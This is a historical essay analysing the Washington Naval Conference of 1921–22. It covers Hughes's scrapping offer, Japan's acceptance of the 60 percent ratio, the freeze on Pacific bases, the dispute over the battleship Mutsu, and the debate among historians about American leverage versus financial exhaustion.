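The United States offered 57 percent of the new tonnage that the three navies would give up. Its share was more than twice Japan's and over three and a half times Britain's, and two of the American battleships were already afloat. Britain could not have made a comparable proposal, because it would have been asking the others to break up 22 ships, most of them already under construction, in return for canceling contracts less than three weeks old. A Japanese offer would have had a similar weakness, since Japan would have been asking the Americans to give up twice as much new tonnage as it gave up itself.

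Hughes could therefore ask Britain and Japan for sacrifices without asking either to give up as much new construction as the United States. He told the conference that no one power should have to make the sacrifice alone. It was harder for Britain or Japan to call the plan unfair when the country best able to pay for a naval race was offering to scrap the most ships.

The unfinished American ships may have been worth less to Washington than they seemed, since Congress might never have paid to finish them. But stopping them mattered to Britain because of the fleet they would have joined. Britain led the United States by 12.1 to 10 in newer ships, and would have trailed by 6.9 to 10 if both sides had finished their new ships.

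### The build-up that most participants expected

Before the speech, most informed people expected an agreement that slowed naval building and let the Americans finish the 1916 program. The General Board's October plan shows what such an agreement might have required. The United States could have finished all fifteen ships and reached a million tons by retiring some older ones. Japan's newer fleet, plus the seven ships it was building or collecting material for, came to almost exactly the 600,000 tons the plan allowed, so Japan would have lost only ships it had not started.

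Britain would have had to build the most to reach the ceiling. Its newer ships came to 604,450 tons, so it needed nearly 400,000 more, the equivalent of about eight G3s, which was roughly Admiral Beatty's program. Under the Board's "limitation," Britain would have had a right to equality but could have achieved it only by paying for the building race it hoped to avoid.

Under the stop-now rule Britain could have equality without building anything, at least for ten years. Winston Churchill told the American ambassador that his hat was "not only off but as high as he could throw it," according to The National Interest. His relief fits both the leverage reading, since he had been calling for new British ships in February, and the exhaustion reading, since Britain could now avoid the expense.

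The proposal gave the British more than they had thought possible, but it also cancelled the ships that Beatty wanted for the fleet and for the armor industry. Japan lost ships as well, in return for the cancellation of a much larger American program. Comparing fleets alone, the Japanese navy might have preferred the build-up, since it would have had about 5.3 tons for every 10 American tons, counting both countries' newer and unfinished ships, and would not have had to scrap any new ships. But 5.3 was less than the six it would have under the proposal, and Japan would have had to pay for the additional ships.

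### Why Hughes made the offer in public

Hughes announced the plan publicly at the conference, and by the next day newspaper readers knew which ships were to be scrapped. A government that refused would have to defend particular ships to taxpayers, and the public would just as easily see any changes it requested. If Hughes had sent the plan to the other governments privately beforehand, their naval staffs could have criticized it in detail before anyone else heard of it.

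Members of Congress put immediate pressure on the foreign delegations by shouting from the galleries for them to reply, and the delegations' leaders gave short speeches before Hughes could close the session. Raza (2022), in *Reporting the Battle for Peace*, a study of the American press at the conference, finds that so many reporters called Hughes's speech a "bombshell" that one magazine complained about the word. The Omaha Bee (1921) printed the terms with a comment praising the Americans for putting the question before "the public opinion of the world" as well as the conference.

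Roosevelt's diary, which Raza also uses, shows that the effect was deliberate. Hughes thought the dramatic opening was the only workable way to get the American public behind the administration. The delegates hoped that the public would then press the Senate to approve a treaty, and that voters abroad would press their governments to agree. Seeing senators cheer the plan gave some reassurance to foreign delegates who remembered the Senate's rejection of Wilson's peace treaty.

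The cheering could also have weakened the American position. It showed how happy Congress was to be rid of the ships, which made it harder to believe that Congress would pay to finish them if the talks failed. Harding was counting on Congress's mood to change if another country refused the proposal. Hughes strengthened the threat to finish the ships by making any refusal public and damaging to the country that refused, though he also made it less likely that anyone would test that threat.

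In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Ernest May writes that Hughes's proposal caught the admirals unawares and that its instant popularity left them powerless to resist. This was true of the American admirals too, since their own government had overruled them.

Raza's evidence comes mostly from American newspapers, many of them from the East Coast, so it cannot show how much pressure British and Japanese ministers felt at home. In Britain, Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere, brothers who owned some of the country's largest newspapers, had already been attacking naval spending for months, and Rothermere called big battleships a "folly." A British government that rejected Hughes's plan would have had to explain to these papers why it preferred to build. But Lloyd George already agreed with them about battleships and had offered Rothermere the post of First Lord of the Admiralty,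 so publicity probably sped up acceptance without changing his mind.

The formal replies came on November 15, three days after the speech. The Spectator reported that Balfour accepted the plan "in spirit and in principle" for Britain, while reminding the conference that the British Empire depended entirely on its sea routes. The other delegations had arrived without complete plans of their own, so the American list became the basis for the negotiations that followed. 1914-1918-online compares the effect of the proposed ratio to an anchor. By the figures in Arms Control Wonk, the treaty required the three navies to give up about 1.78 million tons, only 5 percent less than Hughes had asked for on the first day.

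Delegates who publicly accepted the principle could still dispute the figures. Admiral Kato, speaking for Japan, accepted the plan in principle and promised sweeping reductions, but he said Japan would propose some changes in how the powers used tonnage to measure naval strength.

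## Why Japan accepted 60 percent instead of 70

Kato objected mainly to the American plan's 60 percent ratio for Japan, since his navy had long insisted on 70. Under the final treaty's ceilings, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

### The arithmetic of 70 percent

Under the strategy Japan adopted in 1918, it would open a war with the United States by capturing the American naval base on Luzon, in the Philippines. Japanese planners expected the American fleet to then cross the Pacific, where Japan's fleet would be waiting to destroy it in one great battle. The model was Tsushima, where Japan had beaten a Russian fleet in 1905 after it had sailed from the Baltic. The American ships would arrive short of fuel and in need of repair, with no friendly dockyard nearby, and submarines might have sunk some of them on the way.

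The planners therefore assumed that an attacking fleet needed at least 50 percent more strength than the defenders, as Sadao Asada explains in Goldstein and Maurer. By that rule, Japan needed more than two-thirds of American strength to defend itself, a threshold between the 60 and 70 percent ratios in dispute. The table applies the rule to the 525,000 tons that the treaty eventually allowed the United States.

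| Japan's ratio | Japanese tonnage | American advantage | American losses that would make the fleets equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 367,500 | 1.43 to 1 | 30 percent |
| 65 percent | 341,250 | 1.54 to 1 | 35 percent |
| 60 percent | 315,000 | 1.67 to 1 | 40 percent |

With a Japanese fleet at 70 percent of theirs, the Americans would fall slightly short of the three-to-two advantage they needed, while at 60 percent they would exceed it. American planners seem to have used the same rule. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a confidential American plan for an offensive across the Pacific. From such reports the Naval General Staff, which planned Japan's operations, gathered that the US Navy wanted an advantage of at least three to two. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji thought it natural that two navies working from the same data should reach the same conclusion, and he believed this was why the Americans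 held out for 60 percent and the Japanese for 70.

War games and fleet exercises reinforced the belief in a 70 percent ratio until, in Asada's judgment, it became an obsession. But the ratio measured only ships, and an American fleet's loss of strength while crossing the Pacific would also depend heavily on whether it could refuel and make repairs at Guam or Manila. Kato Tomosaburo, the senior delegate, considered those bases more important than haggling over the ratio.

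### Hughes, Balfour and Kato

Hughes's speech astonished Kato, who nonetheless decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan. According to The Spectator, he replied publicly that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's and so had never contemplated an offensive war. A few days later, the newspapers carried an apparently official statement of his position. It asked only for a proportion of general tonnage "slightly greater than 60 percent," although his own experts called 70 percent an absolute requirement.

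Hughes refused to give Japan a higher ratio. He quoted the statement in a telegram to Charles Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, replying to Warren's telegram of November 17. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes calls the 10:6 ratio essential and warns that giving Japan more because of its national needs would mean going back to competitive building. He told Warren to do his utmost to influence the Japanese government.

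On December 1, Kato tried another approach, suggesting privately to Balfour that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific islands. The two men met with Hughes the next day. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 State Department meeting at which an American diplomat read out part of the minutes. According to those minutes, Kato said he still believed that Japan was entitled to 70 percent but did not want to argue the technical case. He asked the other two how he could justify 60 percent at home. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would do the same in Formosa (now Taiwan), the nearby Pescadores, and Oshima. Even then, he warned, he would find 60 percent hard to accept.

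On December 1, Hughes had at first said that Americans would probably refuse any limit on their right to fortify their own territory. He suggested instead that either country could build fortifications after giving notice, and the other could then leave the naval agreement. On December 2, he said he might consider a freeze on fortifications, but only if Japan accepted the naval plan and the four-power treaty on the Pacific islands, and all the parties to that treaty took on the same obligation.

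Tokyo answered within days. Replying to a telegram of December 3, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported that Foreign Minister Uchida was keeping to a "policy of yielding on ratio" as part of a general Pacific agreement that included fortifications. On December 6 a press message from New York, printed in the Hokitika Guardian (1921), reported that Japan's diplomatic advisory council had approved the American ratio. By December 14 a correspondent in *The Naval Ratio* (Papers Past) reported that Japan's acceptance had reached Washington the week before, along with a plea to keep the battleship *Mutsu*.

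### The two Katos

Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, fought the decision throughout. He believed that a sovereign country was entitled to a fleet as large as anyone's, so he saw 70 percent as the most Japan could concede. He called the American terms an "unequal treaty," the Japanese term for the agreements Western powers had forced on Japan in the nineteenth century, and he was bitter that the British sided with Hughes. But Kato Tomosaburo wired Tokyo that talk of Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy.

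When argument failed, Kato Kanji went behind his chief's back and ordered the delegation's telegraph officer to send his dissenting views straight to the Naval General Staff. But the elder Kato had been using a private channel through the vice-minister of the navy, and had already obtained approval for 60 percent from the government and from Fleet Admiral Togo, the victor of Tsushima, who had great influence among naval officers.

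The Japanese navy's opposition gave Kato Tomosaburo something to bargain with, because he could tell Hughes that the navy would resist. Hughes replied that American military opinion could also reach Congress and the press. Both men were telling the truth about their admirals' opposition, though they had already overruled it.

The way Kato Tomosaburo settled the matter also left the agreement dependent on him. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, a witness saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. Kato Kanji became vice-chief of the Naval General Staff in May 1922. The ailing Kato Tomosaburo reluctantly approved the national defense policy of February 1923, which treated a clash with the United States as inevitable, and he died that August.

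### The fear of a sharper race

During the negotiations, Kato asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo how to respond to the American refusal to change the ratio. In their reply, which Costlow quotes, they still considered 70 percent mandatory but said the conference had to succeed. They warned that if Japan's insistence broke up the talks, a much more intense building race would follow, and it was "obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically." They accepted a lower ratio as unavoidable and left the decision to Kato.

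This is some of the best evidence for the leverage reading. The officers who wrote the reply wanted 70 percent and had no motive to exaggerate American strength, yet they judged that a race would leave Japan worse off than accepting 60 percent. Kato similarly argued to his colleagues that a country as weak as Japan would gain by tying Britain and the United States to 10:10:6.

The reply does not single out the fifteen unfinished American ships, however. The navy's leaders feared what American yards could produce in an open-ended race. Japan could not keep up, partly because the fleet it was building had already stretched its budget. Kato had decided to accept the plan when he heard Hughes's speech, so the reply did not change his mind, but it protected him from the charge that he had given way without the navy's consent.

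Foreign Minister Uchida used a different argument with the Privy Council, the emperor's senior advisers. According to Warren, who heard it from an informant, Uchida said that Britain, the United States and France would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. The councilors understood that the government would not insist on 70 percent, and they did not discuss it. If the account is accurate, Japan's diplomats worried at least as much about losing Britain's support as about American shipbuilding.

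Fear of a naval arms race explains Japan's desire for a treaty better than it explains the 60 percent figure. Hughes also wanted to avoid a race, and he could have conceded 65 percent and still achieved most of his aims, so his refusal needs further explanation.

### What the codebreakers told Hughes

Hughes may have known Japan would give way. The State Department and the Army jointly funded Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau, nicknamed the Black Chamber. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau broke the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months.

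Tokyo sent the most important telegram on November 28, and Yardley later printed it in his memoir, *The American Black Chamber* (1931). It instructed Kato to avoid a clash with the United States and to fall back from 70 percent to 65 if necessary. If that failed, he could accept 60 percent while seeking a guarantee that the powers would at least not expand their Pacific defenses. Even 65 percent fell slightly short of the navy's own three-to-two rule, so the government had already stopped treating the rule as binding.

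Hughes proposed 60 percent on November 12 and told Warren about a week later that it was essential. The telegram of November 28 could therefore have affected only the later talks, not his choice of that figure or his initial refusal to change it. If Yardley's staff had decrypted it by December 2, Hughes already knew that Tokyo had authorized 60 percent with a freeze on bases when Kato told him how hard it would be to accept exactly those terms.

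Public sources had already suggested that Japan might accept 60 percent. Kato's published statement had asked for only slightly more than that. A United Press message from Tokyo on November 26, preserved by Papers Past, reported that some well-informed Japanese thought an assurance of peace in the Pacific would make the ratio relatively trivial. Uchida then told Warren directly that Japan would yield.

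American intelligence agencies have disagreed about how much the codebreaking mattered. The National Security Agency credits Yardley's bureau with helping the United States out-negotiate Japan. The U.S. Defense Department's *United States Cryptologic History* says the decoded telegrams helped the Americans push Japan down to its minimum, but notes that the *New York Times* guessed that minimum and that the same ratio might have emerged anyway.

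The caution seems right, partly because Britain, which could not intercept Tokyo's key instructions, demanded the same ratio as the United States did. British codebreakers could also read Japan's main codes, but Tokyo sent these instructions straight to Washington over cables that Britain could not tap. Yardley's work probably made Hughes more confident in December that he did not have to settle for 65 percent, but it did not give him his bargaining position.

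### The freeze on Pacific bases

The telegram of November 28 also showed what Japan wanted in return for accepting 60 percent, and Hughes agreed to most of it. Article XIX of the treaty barred new fortifications and bases, as well as any expansion of repair facilities or coastal defenses. It covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii, which Kato had asked to include. Britain accepted the freeze for Hong Kong and British islands east of 110 degrees longitude, except those near Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Japanese territories covered included the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores. The negotiators were still settling the terms in late January. A dispatch of January 30 in Papers Past's *Arms Conference* reported that Japan's reply had just arrived.

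The American naval writer reprinted by Teaching American History thought this clause mattered far more than the ratio, and called the argument over 60 or 70 percent "a cloud of dust." Guam is 3,300 miles from Hawaii, and Manila is another 1,500 miles beyond that. A fleet from Hawaii could reach Guam, but not the Philippines, without refueling. The writer argued that without a secure base at Guam, the American battle fleet would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, whatever its size. Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks, and the Americans would need some three years to win back a base in the region.

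The writer wanted a strong American presence in East Asia and probably made the Japanese plan sound more cunning than it was. The reasoning still shows the weakness in the 70 percent doctrine. Japan's admirals wanted the extra ships in case an American fleet reached the western Pacific in good condition, and the freeze on Pacific bases made such an arrival much less likely. Kato could reasonably think that 60 percent without developed American bases was at least as safe as 70 percent with them.

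The concession cost Washington little money, because the United States had no prospect of building the bases. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, where officials discussed whether to renew the freeze, Admiral William Standley observed that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years and failed to fortify them. The treaty had forbidden the work for fourteen of those years. But the United States had also done little in the 23 years before the conference, and a Congress that was cutting the number of sailors was unlikely to pay for a fortress at Guam.

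Britain gave up the right to strengthen Hong Kong, which an enemy could attack from the Chinese mainland. It kept that right at Singapore, which lay west of the 110-degree line and where it was planning a large base. Japan had to stop work already in progress. In March 1922 Japan's consul-general in Sydney announced that his country was halting fortification of the Bonins and Oshima but keeping the existing works on Formosa and the Pescadores, according to The Press' *Pacific Fortifications* (1922).

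American building power was enough to defeat Japan's demand for 70 percent, but Hughes still had to make a concession to get 60. To keep the advantage in ships that American planners wanted for a war with Japan, he agreed to a freeze on fortifications that gave up the bases they would have needed to use it. The freeze was therefore a small concession only as long as nobody expected to fight such a war.

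Japan might have accepted 60 percent without the freeze. Kato had instructions to try for it but not to walk out if he failed, and the navy's leaders feared a breakdown of the talks more than a bad ratio. Hughes never tested this. Refusing the freeze would have risked the treaty to preserve the right to build bases that Congress was not going to fund.

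## The battleship Mutsu and the price of keeping it

Kato Tomosaburo gave up the 70 percent ratio but insisted on keeping *Mutsu*. The battleship had 16-inch guns and, according to Maurer in Goldstein and Maurer, was faster than any battleship in the American navy. Hughes had listed it among the unfinished ships that Japan was to scrap, but the Japanese replied that it was finished. This mattered because the stop-now rule required scrapping new battleships still under construction but not those already in the fleet.

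### Whether the ship was finished

The Yokosuka Navy Yard laid *Mutsu*'s keel on June 1, 1918, and launched the hull on May 31, 1920. According to MaritimeQuest's *Mutsu* (2007), the navy commissioned the ship on October 24, 1921, which was 19 days before Hughes spoke. A trial record at the University of Tokyo's Kashiwa Library, dated October 14, summarizes a preliminary run at full power, so the engines were working by then. The ship had a captain, Komaki Shizen, and joined the First Fleet's leading battleship division before the end of the year, according to WW2DB.

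The American proposal, printed in Harding and Hughes, describes *Mutsu* only as "launched." It uses the same word for two American battleships that were still many months from completion.

Some work on *Mutsu* probably remained in November. Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925* describes the ship as still fitting out when the conference met, but also says the navy had commissioned it a few weeks earlier. Both can be true, because a navy can commission a ship before the work is finished. The October trial tested the engines, so it is not evidence about the state of the guns. Maurer calls *Mutsu* "largely completed" by the end of 1921 and says Japan hurried the work to present the conference with a fait accompli. Japanese planners had considered a freeze of all fleets at their existing size, so they had a reason to hurry even without knowing what Hughes would propose.

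I think most readers of the rule would agree that Japan had the better argument, since a commissioned ship that had steamed at full power was part of the navy's existing strength. But Hughes also wanted each country to keep one recently completed ship, and *Mutsu* would give Japan two.

The Japanese public also had a stake in the ship, because schoolchildren's donations had paid for part of it, according to Old Tokyo. The donations can only have covered a small share of the cost, since the government had approved the battleship as part of its naval program. Still, a minister would have found it harder to explain the loss of a ship that families had given money for than one few people had heard of. Kato cited strong feeling throughout Japan when he pleaded to keep *Mutsu*. He had also just overruled his own experts on the ratio, and keeping the ship gave him something to show them.

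### The bargaining of December 12–14

The dispute was deadlocked by the end of November, according to Wright's account for Navy General Board. Hughes, Balfour and Kato discussed it privately on December 12, with Hankey taking notes. Hughes said that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would "have to build."

The next day he proposed to finish *Colorado* and *Washington*. Balfour objected that Britain had no comparable ships. He said that even *Hood* had been designed before Jutland and only altered afterward. He asked for two of the G3 battle cruisers and offered to scrap more old ships in return. Kato had no instructions from Tokyo but said he would personally take the risk of agreeing. Wright infers that Japan wanted *Mutsu* to counter the American fleet, not the British one. Kato's answer also shows how much he wanted to keep the ship, since he was prepared to let Britain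 build two much larger ones in exchange.

Hughes refused the G3s and insisted on a limit of 35,000 tons. His opening proposal had already set this limit for the replacement ships that navies would build after the naval holiday, and he now applied it to Britain ten years early. Balfour argued that Britain needed larger ships because its older ones were inferior.

On December 14 Balfour offered to scrap four older battleships in return for two G3s, and Hughes at first asked Britain to scrap the battle cruiser *Tiger* as well. The two G3s would have added about 96,000 tons. Without the four battleships, the British fleet would have totaled about 585,000 tons, 11 percent more than the American fleet. Scrapping *Tiger* too would have reduced the British total to about 556,000 tons, slightly less than Britain kept under the treaty. The negotiators could therefore have balanced the totals even with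 the G3s.

A British G3 battlecruiser would have been larger than any ship the United States was giving up, and Hughes would have had to explain to Congress why Americans should scrap 43,000-ton ships while Britain began bigger ones. Exempting Britain from the 35,000-ton limit would also have made it harder to enforce the limit on later replacements. Balfour gave way and accepted two ships within the limit, which became *Nelson* and *Rodney*.

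Hughes read the terms to the naval subcommittee on December 15. He later suggested finishing *West Virginia* instead of *Washington*, reasoning that the Navy should complete the ships on which it had spent the most. The British list also changed slightly. Wright names *Erin* as the fourth battleship in Balfour's bargain, but the treaty lists *Thunderer*.

### What each navy kept and gave up

The table uses the treaty's tonnages, some of which differ from those in Hughes's November proposal. The "before" column shows each fleet as it would have been if Japan had scrapped *Mutsu* and kept the older battleship *Settsu*. The tonnage for *Settsu* is approximate.

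| | New ships kept or built | Older ships scrapped in exchange | Fleet before, in tons | Fleet after, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* (33,800) | *Settsu* (about 21,000) | about 288,500 | 301,320 |
| United States | *Colorado*, *West Virginia* (65,200) | *Delaware*, *North Dakota* (40,000) | 500,650 | 525,850 |
| Britain | *Nelson*, *Rodney* (up to 70,000) | *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion*, *Thunderer* (91,500) | 580,450 | 558,950 |
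| All three | 169,000 | about 152,500 | about 1,369,600 | 1,386,120 |

The ratio of American, British and Japanese tonnage moved from 10:11.6:5.8 to 10:10.6:5.7. Japan's tonnage relative to the United States' hardly changed, while Britain's lead over the Americans shrank from 16 percent to 6. The combined tonnage of the three fleets rose by just over 1 percent.

New construction rose much more. Hughes's plan included none during the holiday, but the settlement added five ships with a combined tonnage five times that of *Mutsu*.

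If Japan had exchanged *Settsu* for *Mutsu* and the other powers had changed nothing, the ratio of Japanese to American tonnage would have been 6.0 to 10 by the treaty's figures, which was the ratio Hughes wanted, and about 6.2 to 10 by his November figures. Neither ratio would have justified two more American battleships. Hughes's objection makes sense only if post-Jutland ships are counted separately, as they are in the treaty's tables.

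| Post-Jutland ships | Hughes's plan | *Mutsu* kept, no compensation | Treaty, with new ships complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Britain | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio by tonnage | 10:12.6:10.4 | 10:12.6:20.7 | 10:11.4:6.9 |

By this count, Japan lost by keeping *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan would have left it level with the United States in the newest ships, but the settlement left it with two against three. Kato had known since December 12 that the United States and Britain would build in response, and he kept the ship anyway. Feeling among the public and in his navy probably mattered more to him than the balance of modern ships. He may also have noticed that the 6.9 ratio was very close to the 70 percent his admirals had wanted, though it covered only these few ships.

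The American claim to compensation depended on which ships counted as post-Jutland. In December 1922 Leopold Amery, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that the United States already had three completed ships embodying the lessons of Jutland, with two more building (Hansard, 1922). He was presumably including *California* and *Tennessee*, which the treaty's tables class as pre-Jutland. If so, the Americans would have had three modern ships to Japan's two without finishing any more. Britain's claim was stronger because it had only *Hood*, which Amery said embodied the lessons only partially.

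Only Britain gained the right to lay down new capital ships at once. Wright calls this concession a small win for Balfour within a larger American one. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, predicted in his report to his government, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, that *Hood* and the two new battleships would be the most powerful warships in the world. According to an item in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, Britain would have the largest warships afloat once the new ships were complete.

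Not everyone in London wanted the two new ships. In May 1922 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government could put off the decision for a year, since it planned to spend only £127,040 on each ship that year. Austen Chamberlain replied that Britain had accepted Hughes's original plan on condition that the others accepted it without qualification. Once Japan kept *Mutsu* and the Americans finished two ships, Britain had "no alternative" but to build two to maintain the ratios (Hansard, 1922). Chamberlain overstated the case, because the treaty permitted Britain to build the ships but did not require it to; the word used is "may". Without them Britain would have kept the four old battleships and a fleet of 580,450 tons, still larger than the American one. But it would have been short of modern ships, as Admiral Beatty had complained from the start.

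### Why a nearly finished ship is hard to trade

Canceling a warship saves the most money early in its construction. By the time *Mutsu* ran its trials, Japan had spent nearly all the money needed to build it, so scrapping it would have saved little except running costs. Japan would also have given up a ship with its whole service life ahead. Because *Mutsu* was so close to service, it worried the other navies more than a newly laid keel would have, and they wanted more in return for letting Japan keep it.

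Ships were hardest to trade when they were both new and finished. The seven older ships scrapped to make room for the new ones had been complete for years, and their owners gave them up with little trouble.

Maurer cites the dispute as evidence that after another year of construction "the political will to scrap these ships might not exist." In this view, *Mutsu* was an early example of what would have happened to many other ships.

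The ships that the three governments did scrap suggest that a ship became hard to give up only very late in construction. Hughes offered on November 12 to give up all fifteen unfinished American ships, although he said some were more than 80 percent complete. The Americans scrapped *Washington*, which was three-quarters complete. Japan gave up *Kaga* and *Tosa* as battleships even though its yards expected to finish both in 1922. Of the 26 new ships on Hughes's list, only *Mutsu*, *Colorado* and *West Virginia* joined the battle fleets. The other 23 made up about 91 percent of the tonnage, and the treaty allowed navies to convert a few of them into aircraft carriers.

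The example of *Washington* slightly exaggerates how willing the Americans were to give up ships, because they kept two of its sisters when they gave it up. But Hughes had offered to scrap all three before anyone raised the question of compensation, so the exchange cannot explain his offer.

A year's delay would therefore have caused the most trouble over about five ships. *Kaga* and *Tosa* would have been in service if the Japanese yards had kept to their schedule, and the three unfinished ships of the Colorado class would have been close to entering service. Maurer estimates that the more advanced South Dakotas and battle cruisers would have been a little over half complete, less than *Washington* was when the Americans gave it up. Maurer seems right that waiting was dangerous but too pessimistic about most of the hulls.

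Japan's insistence on keeping *Mutsu* led to two more battleships for the United States and two for Britain. Those five ships might still have been enough to ruin the plan. At the same rate, keeping *Kaga* and *Tosa* would have led to four more each for the United States and Britain. The Americans would have had to finish some of the South Dakotas, and Britain would have needed about as many new ships as Beatty had originally requested. The result would have been much closer to the General Board's managed build-up than to Hughes's proposal.

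A rule that spares finished ships gives governments a reason to finish them before the talks begin. Harding had proposed the conference by July 1921, more than three months before Japan commissioned *Mutsu*. Hughes kept the plan secret and proposed that construction stop at once, which left shipyards no time to rush any other ship into service.

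## Historians on American leverage and shared financial exhaustion

Historians explain the treaty in four main ways, and many accept more than one. Some emphasize American leverage, and others emphasize shared financial exhaustion. Two influential books of the 1970s put more weight on domestic politics, especially its effect on what the Americans offered. John Maurer accepts much of this and adds that the result depended on diplomacy and timing, because hardly anyone had expected such drastic terms.

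Historians disagree partly because they ask different questions. Explaining why Harding made the offer may do little to explain why Tokyo accepted it.

### What the historians had to work with

Harold and Margaret Sprout published the first serious history of the conference, *Toward a New Order of Sea Power*, in 1940. According to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the Sprouts credited the conference with preventing an arms race but thought it also encouraged the democracies to rely too much on goodwill. When they wrote, Japan was already at war in China and Britain's cabinet papers were still closed. Gamble notes that their account emphasizes the American side.

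British records of the period became available in the later 1960s, and several new histories soon replaced the Sprouts' book. They included Thomas Buckley's *The United States and the Washington Conference* (1970) and Roger Dingman's *Power in the Pacific* (1976). Sadao Asada later drew on Japanese naval records that earlier historians had not used.

Gaps in the British papers make it hard to establish what the cabinet meant to do about its four battle cruisers if the talks collapsed, the point that matters most to this argument. Gamble found that cabinet records too often give the conclusions with only a brief summary of the discussion. Lloyd George preferred to argue aloud, and neither of the Geddes brothers left any papers.

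Several of these writers were also arguing about the arms control of their own day. Bruce Berkowitz's *Calculated Risks* (1987) and Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) used the treaty to question what arms control can achieve. Maurer accuses Berkowitz of reading the Soviet-American experience back into the 1920s. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) calls for the same caution, because it uses the treaty to support rebuilding American nuclear forces.

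### Whether the cuts would have come anyway

Berkowitz argues that domestic politics ruled out heavy spending on battleships, so the treaty "may have been, in reality, irrelevant." Gray similarly holds that arms control works only when nobody really needs it. Costlow argues more mildly that the treaty followed a political direction that all three governments had already taken. As chancellor of the exchequer in 1927, Winston Churchill similarly argued that reason and each country's economic circumstances were the real limits on navies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. But he was then in charge of the budget, and in February 1921 he had wanted four new capital ships a year.

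In 1921 the Diet, Congress and the House of Commons all voted money for capital ships, and Britain signed its contracts less than three weeks before the conference. If these writers are right, the three governments should have been stopping work on their own by that autumn. The delegates also bargained hard over the ratio and a single Japanese battleship, which they had little reason to do if nobody was going to build beyond the limits anyway.

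The failure of the 1919 talks also counts against the exhaustion reading, though its supporters could answer that only Britain was short of money then, since the American and Japanese slumps began in 1920. Britain's economy also got worse after the talks. Maurer and Maurer report that its output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, a drop it did not match until 2020.

The answer is partly persuasive, but it also shows why financial exhaustion was not enough. When only Britain was tired of building, it canceled three ships while the Americans continued with theirs. Two years later, during a much deeper slump, the British government ordered four battle cruisers. Ministers who disliked the expense were evidently still willing to accept it when the alternative was falling behind.

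Spending after the treaty suggests that the reluctance to spend was mainly about battleships. American naval appropriations stayed near $350 million a year through the 1920s, according to Buckley, who thinks the country could have afforded $100 million more. For comparison, Americans had spent about $3 billion a year on alcohol before Prohibition. William Braisted suggested to Buckley that the money saved on battleships went largely into two aircraft carriers and naval aviation. Britain, supposedly exhausted, laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage after the treaty as the United States and Japan combined, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article.

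Berkowitz himself argues that the competition moved into cruisers and submarines, much as inflation survives price controls. This is in tension with the argument that voters would not pay for a naval race. Because cruisers were far cheaper than battleships, both arguments can hold, but only if the second is narrowed to the claim that, without a treaty, the three navies would probably have built some battleships but fewer than they planned.

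Maurer also objects that Berkowitz expects governments to scrap old weapons and protect promising new ones, whereas at Washington they kept most of their older battleships and gave up the new ones. This is evidence against Berkowitz's general theory of arms control but not against the exhaustion reading, because most of the possible savings came from abandoning the unfinished ships.

### What American capacity explains

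Maurer and Maurer think that domestic pressure brought the three governments to the conference but that the prospect of an American buildup led them to agree. They quote Austen Chamberlain, who as chancellor saw "little doubt that the United States, with their superior resources, would outstrip us." Chamberlain's job was to resist spending, so he had a reason to make the race look hopeless. The Admiralty's projections are better evidence because the Admiralty wanted to build. According to Maurer, they showed that the United States could stay ahead of Britain in an all-out competition.

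Costlow adds that governments negotiate because they fear losing an arms race, not just having one. Costlow also holds that the governments had already decided to cut back. The two arguments can be reconciled if American capacity was one reason for those decisions, as it was for Kato Tomosaburo.

But capacity alone had not forced an agreement in 1919, and at Washington Hughes could not use it to win the limits he wanted on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The French refused, and Buckley thinks the British would probably have blocked the idea if the French had not, because Balfour had instructions to accept no limit on cruiser numbers. The United States was equally wealthy in the talks on capital ships, but it had fifteen of those under construction and was short of modern cruisers.

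The Americans tried again at Geneva in 1927. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, on the eve of the talks Admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if they did not accept 10:10:6 for smaller warships. The conference ended without a treaty, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers, so it is an imperfect test of the threat to Japan. Still, it suggests that ships under construction gave the Americans more leverage than national income did.

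Rivals also had to believe that the Americans would use their wealth. According to Maurer and Maurer, Japan's naval leaders argued in the 1930s that American economic strength would matter little if American politicians lacked the will to build. Japan then abandoned the treaties, although the United States was still far richer. Maurer and Maurer blame President Franklin Roosevelt's early restraint. That explanation looks too simple, because Roosevelt ordered new cruisers soon after taking office and persuaded Congress a year later to approve more than a hundred ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. Japan's leaders may have underestimated the American will to build.

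Supporters of the leverage reading also have to explain why the United States settled for equality with Britain. One reason, Braisted notes, is that American admirals asked for no more than equality. Another is that the British would probably have built ships rather than accept second place. Lloyd George told friends that he "would pawn his shirt" rather than let America dominate the seas.

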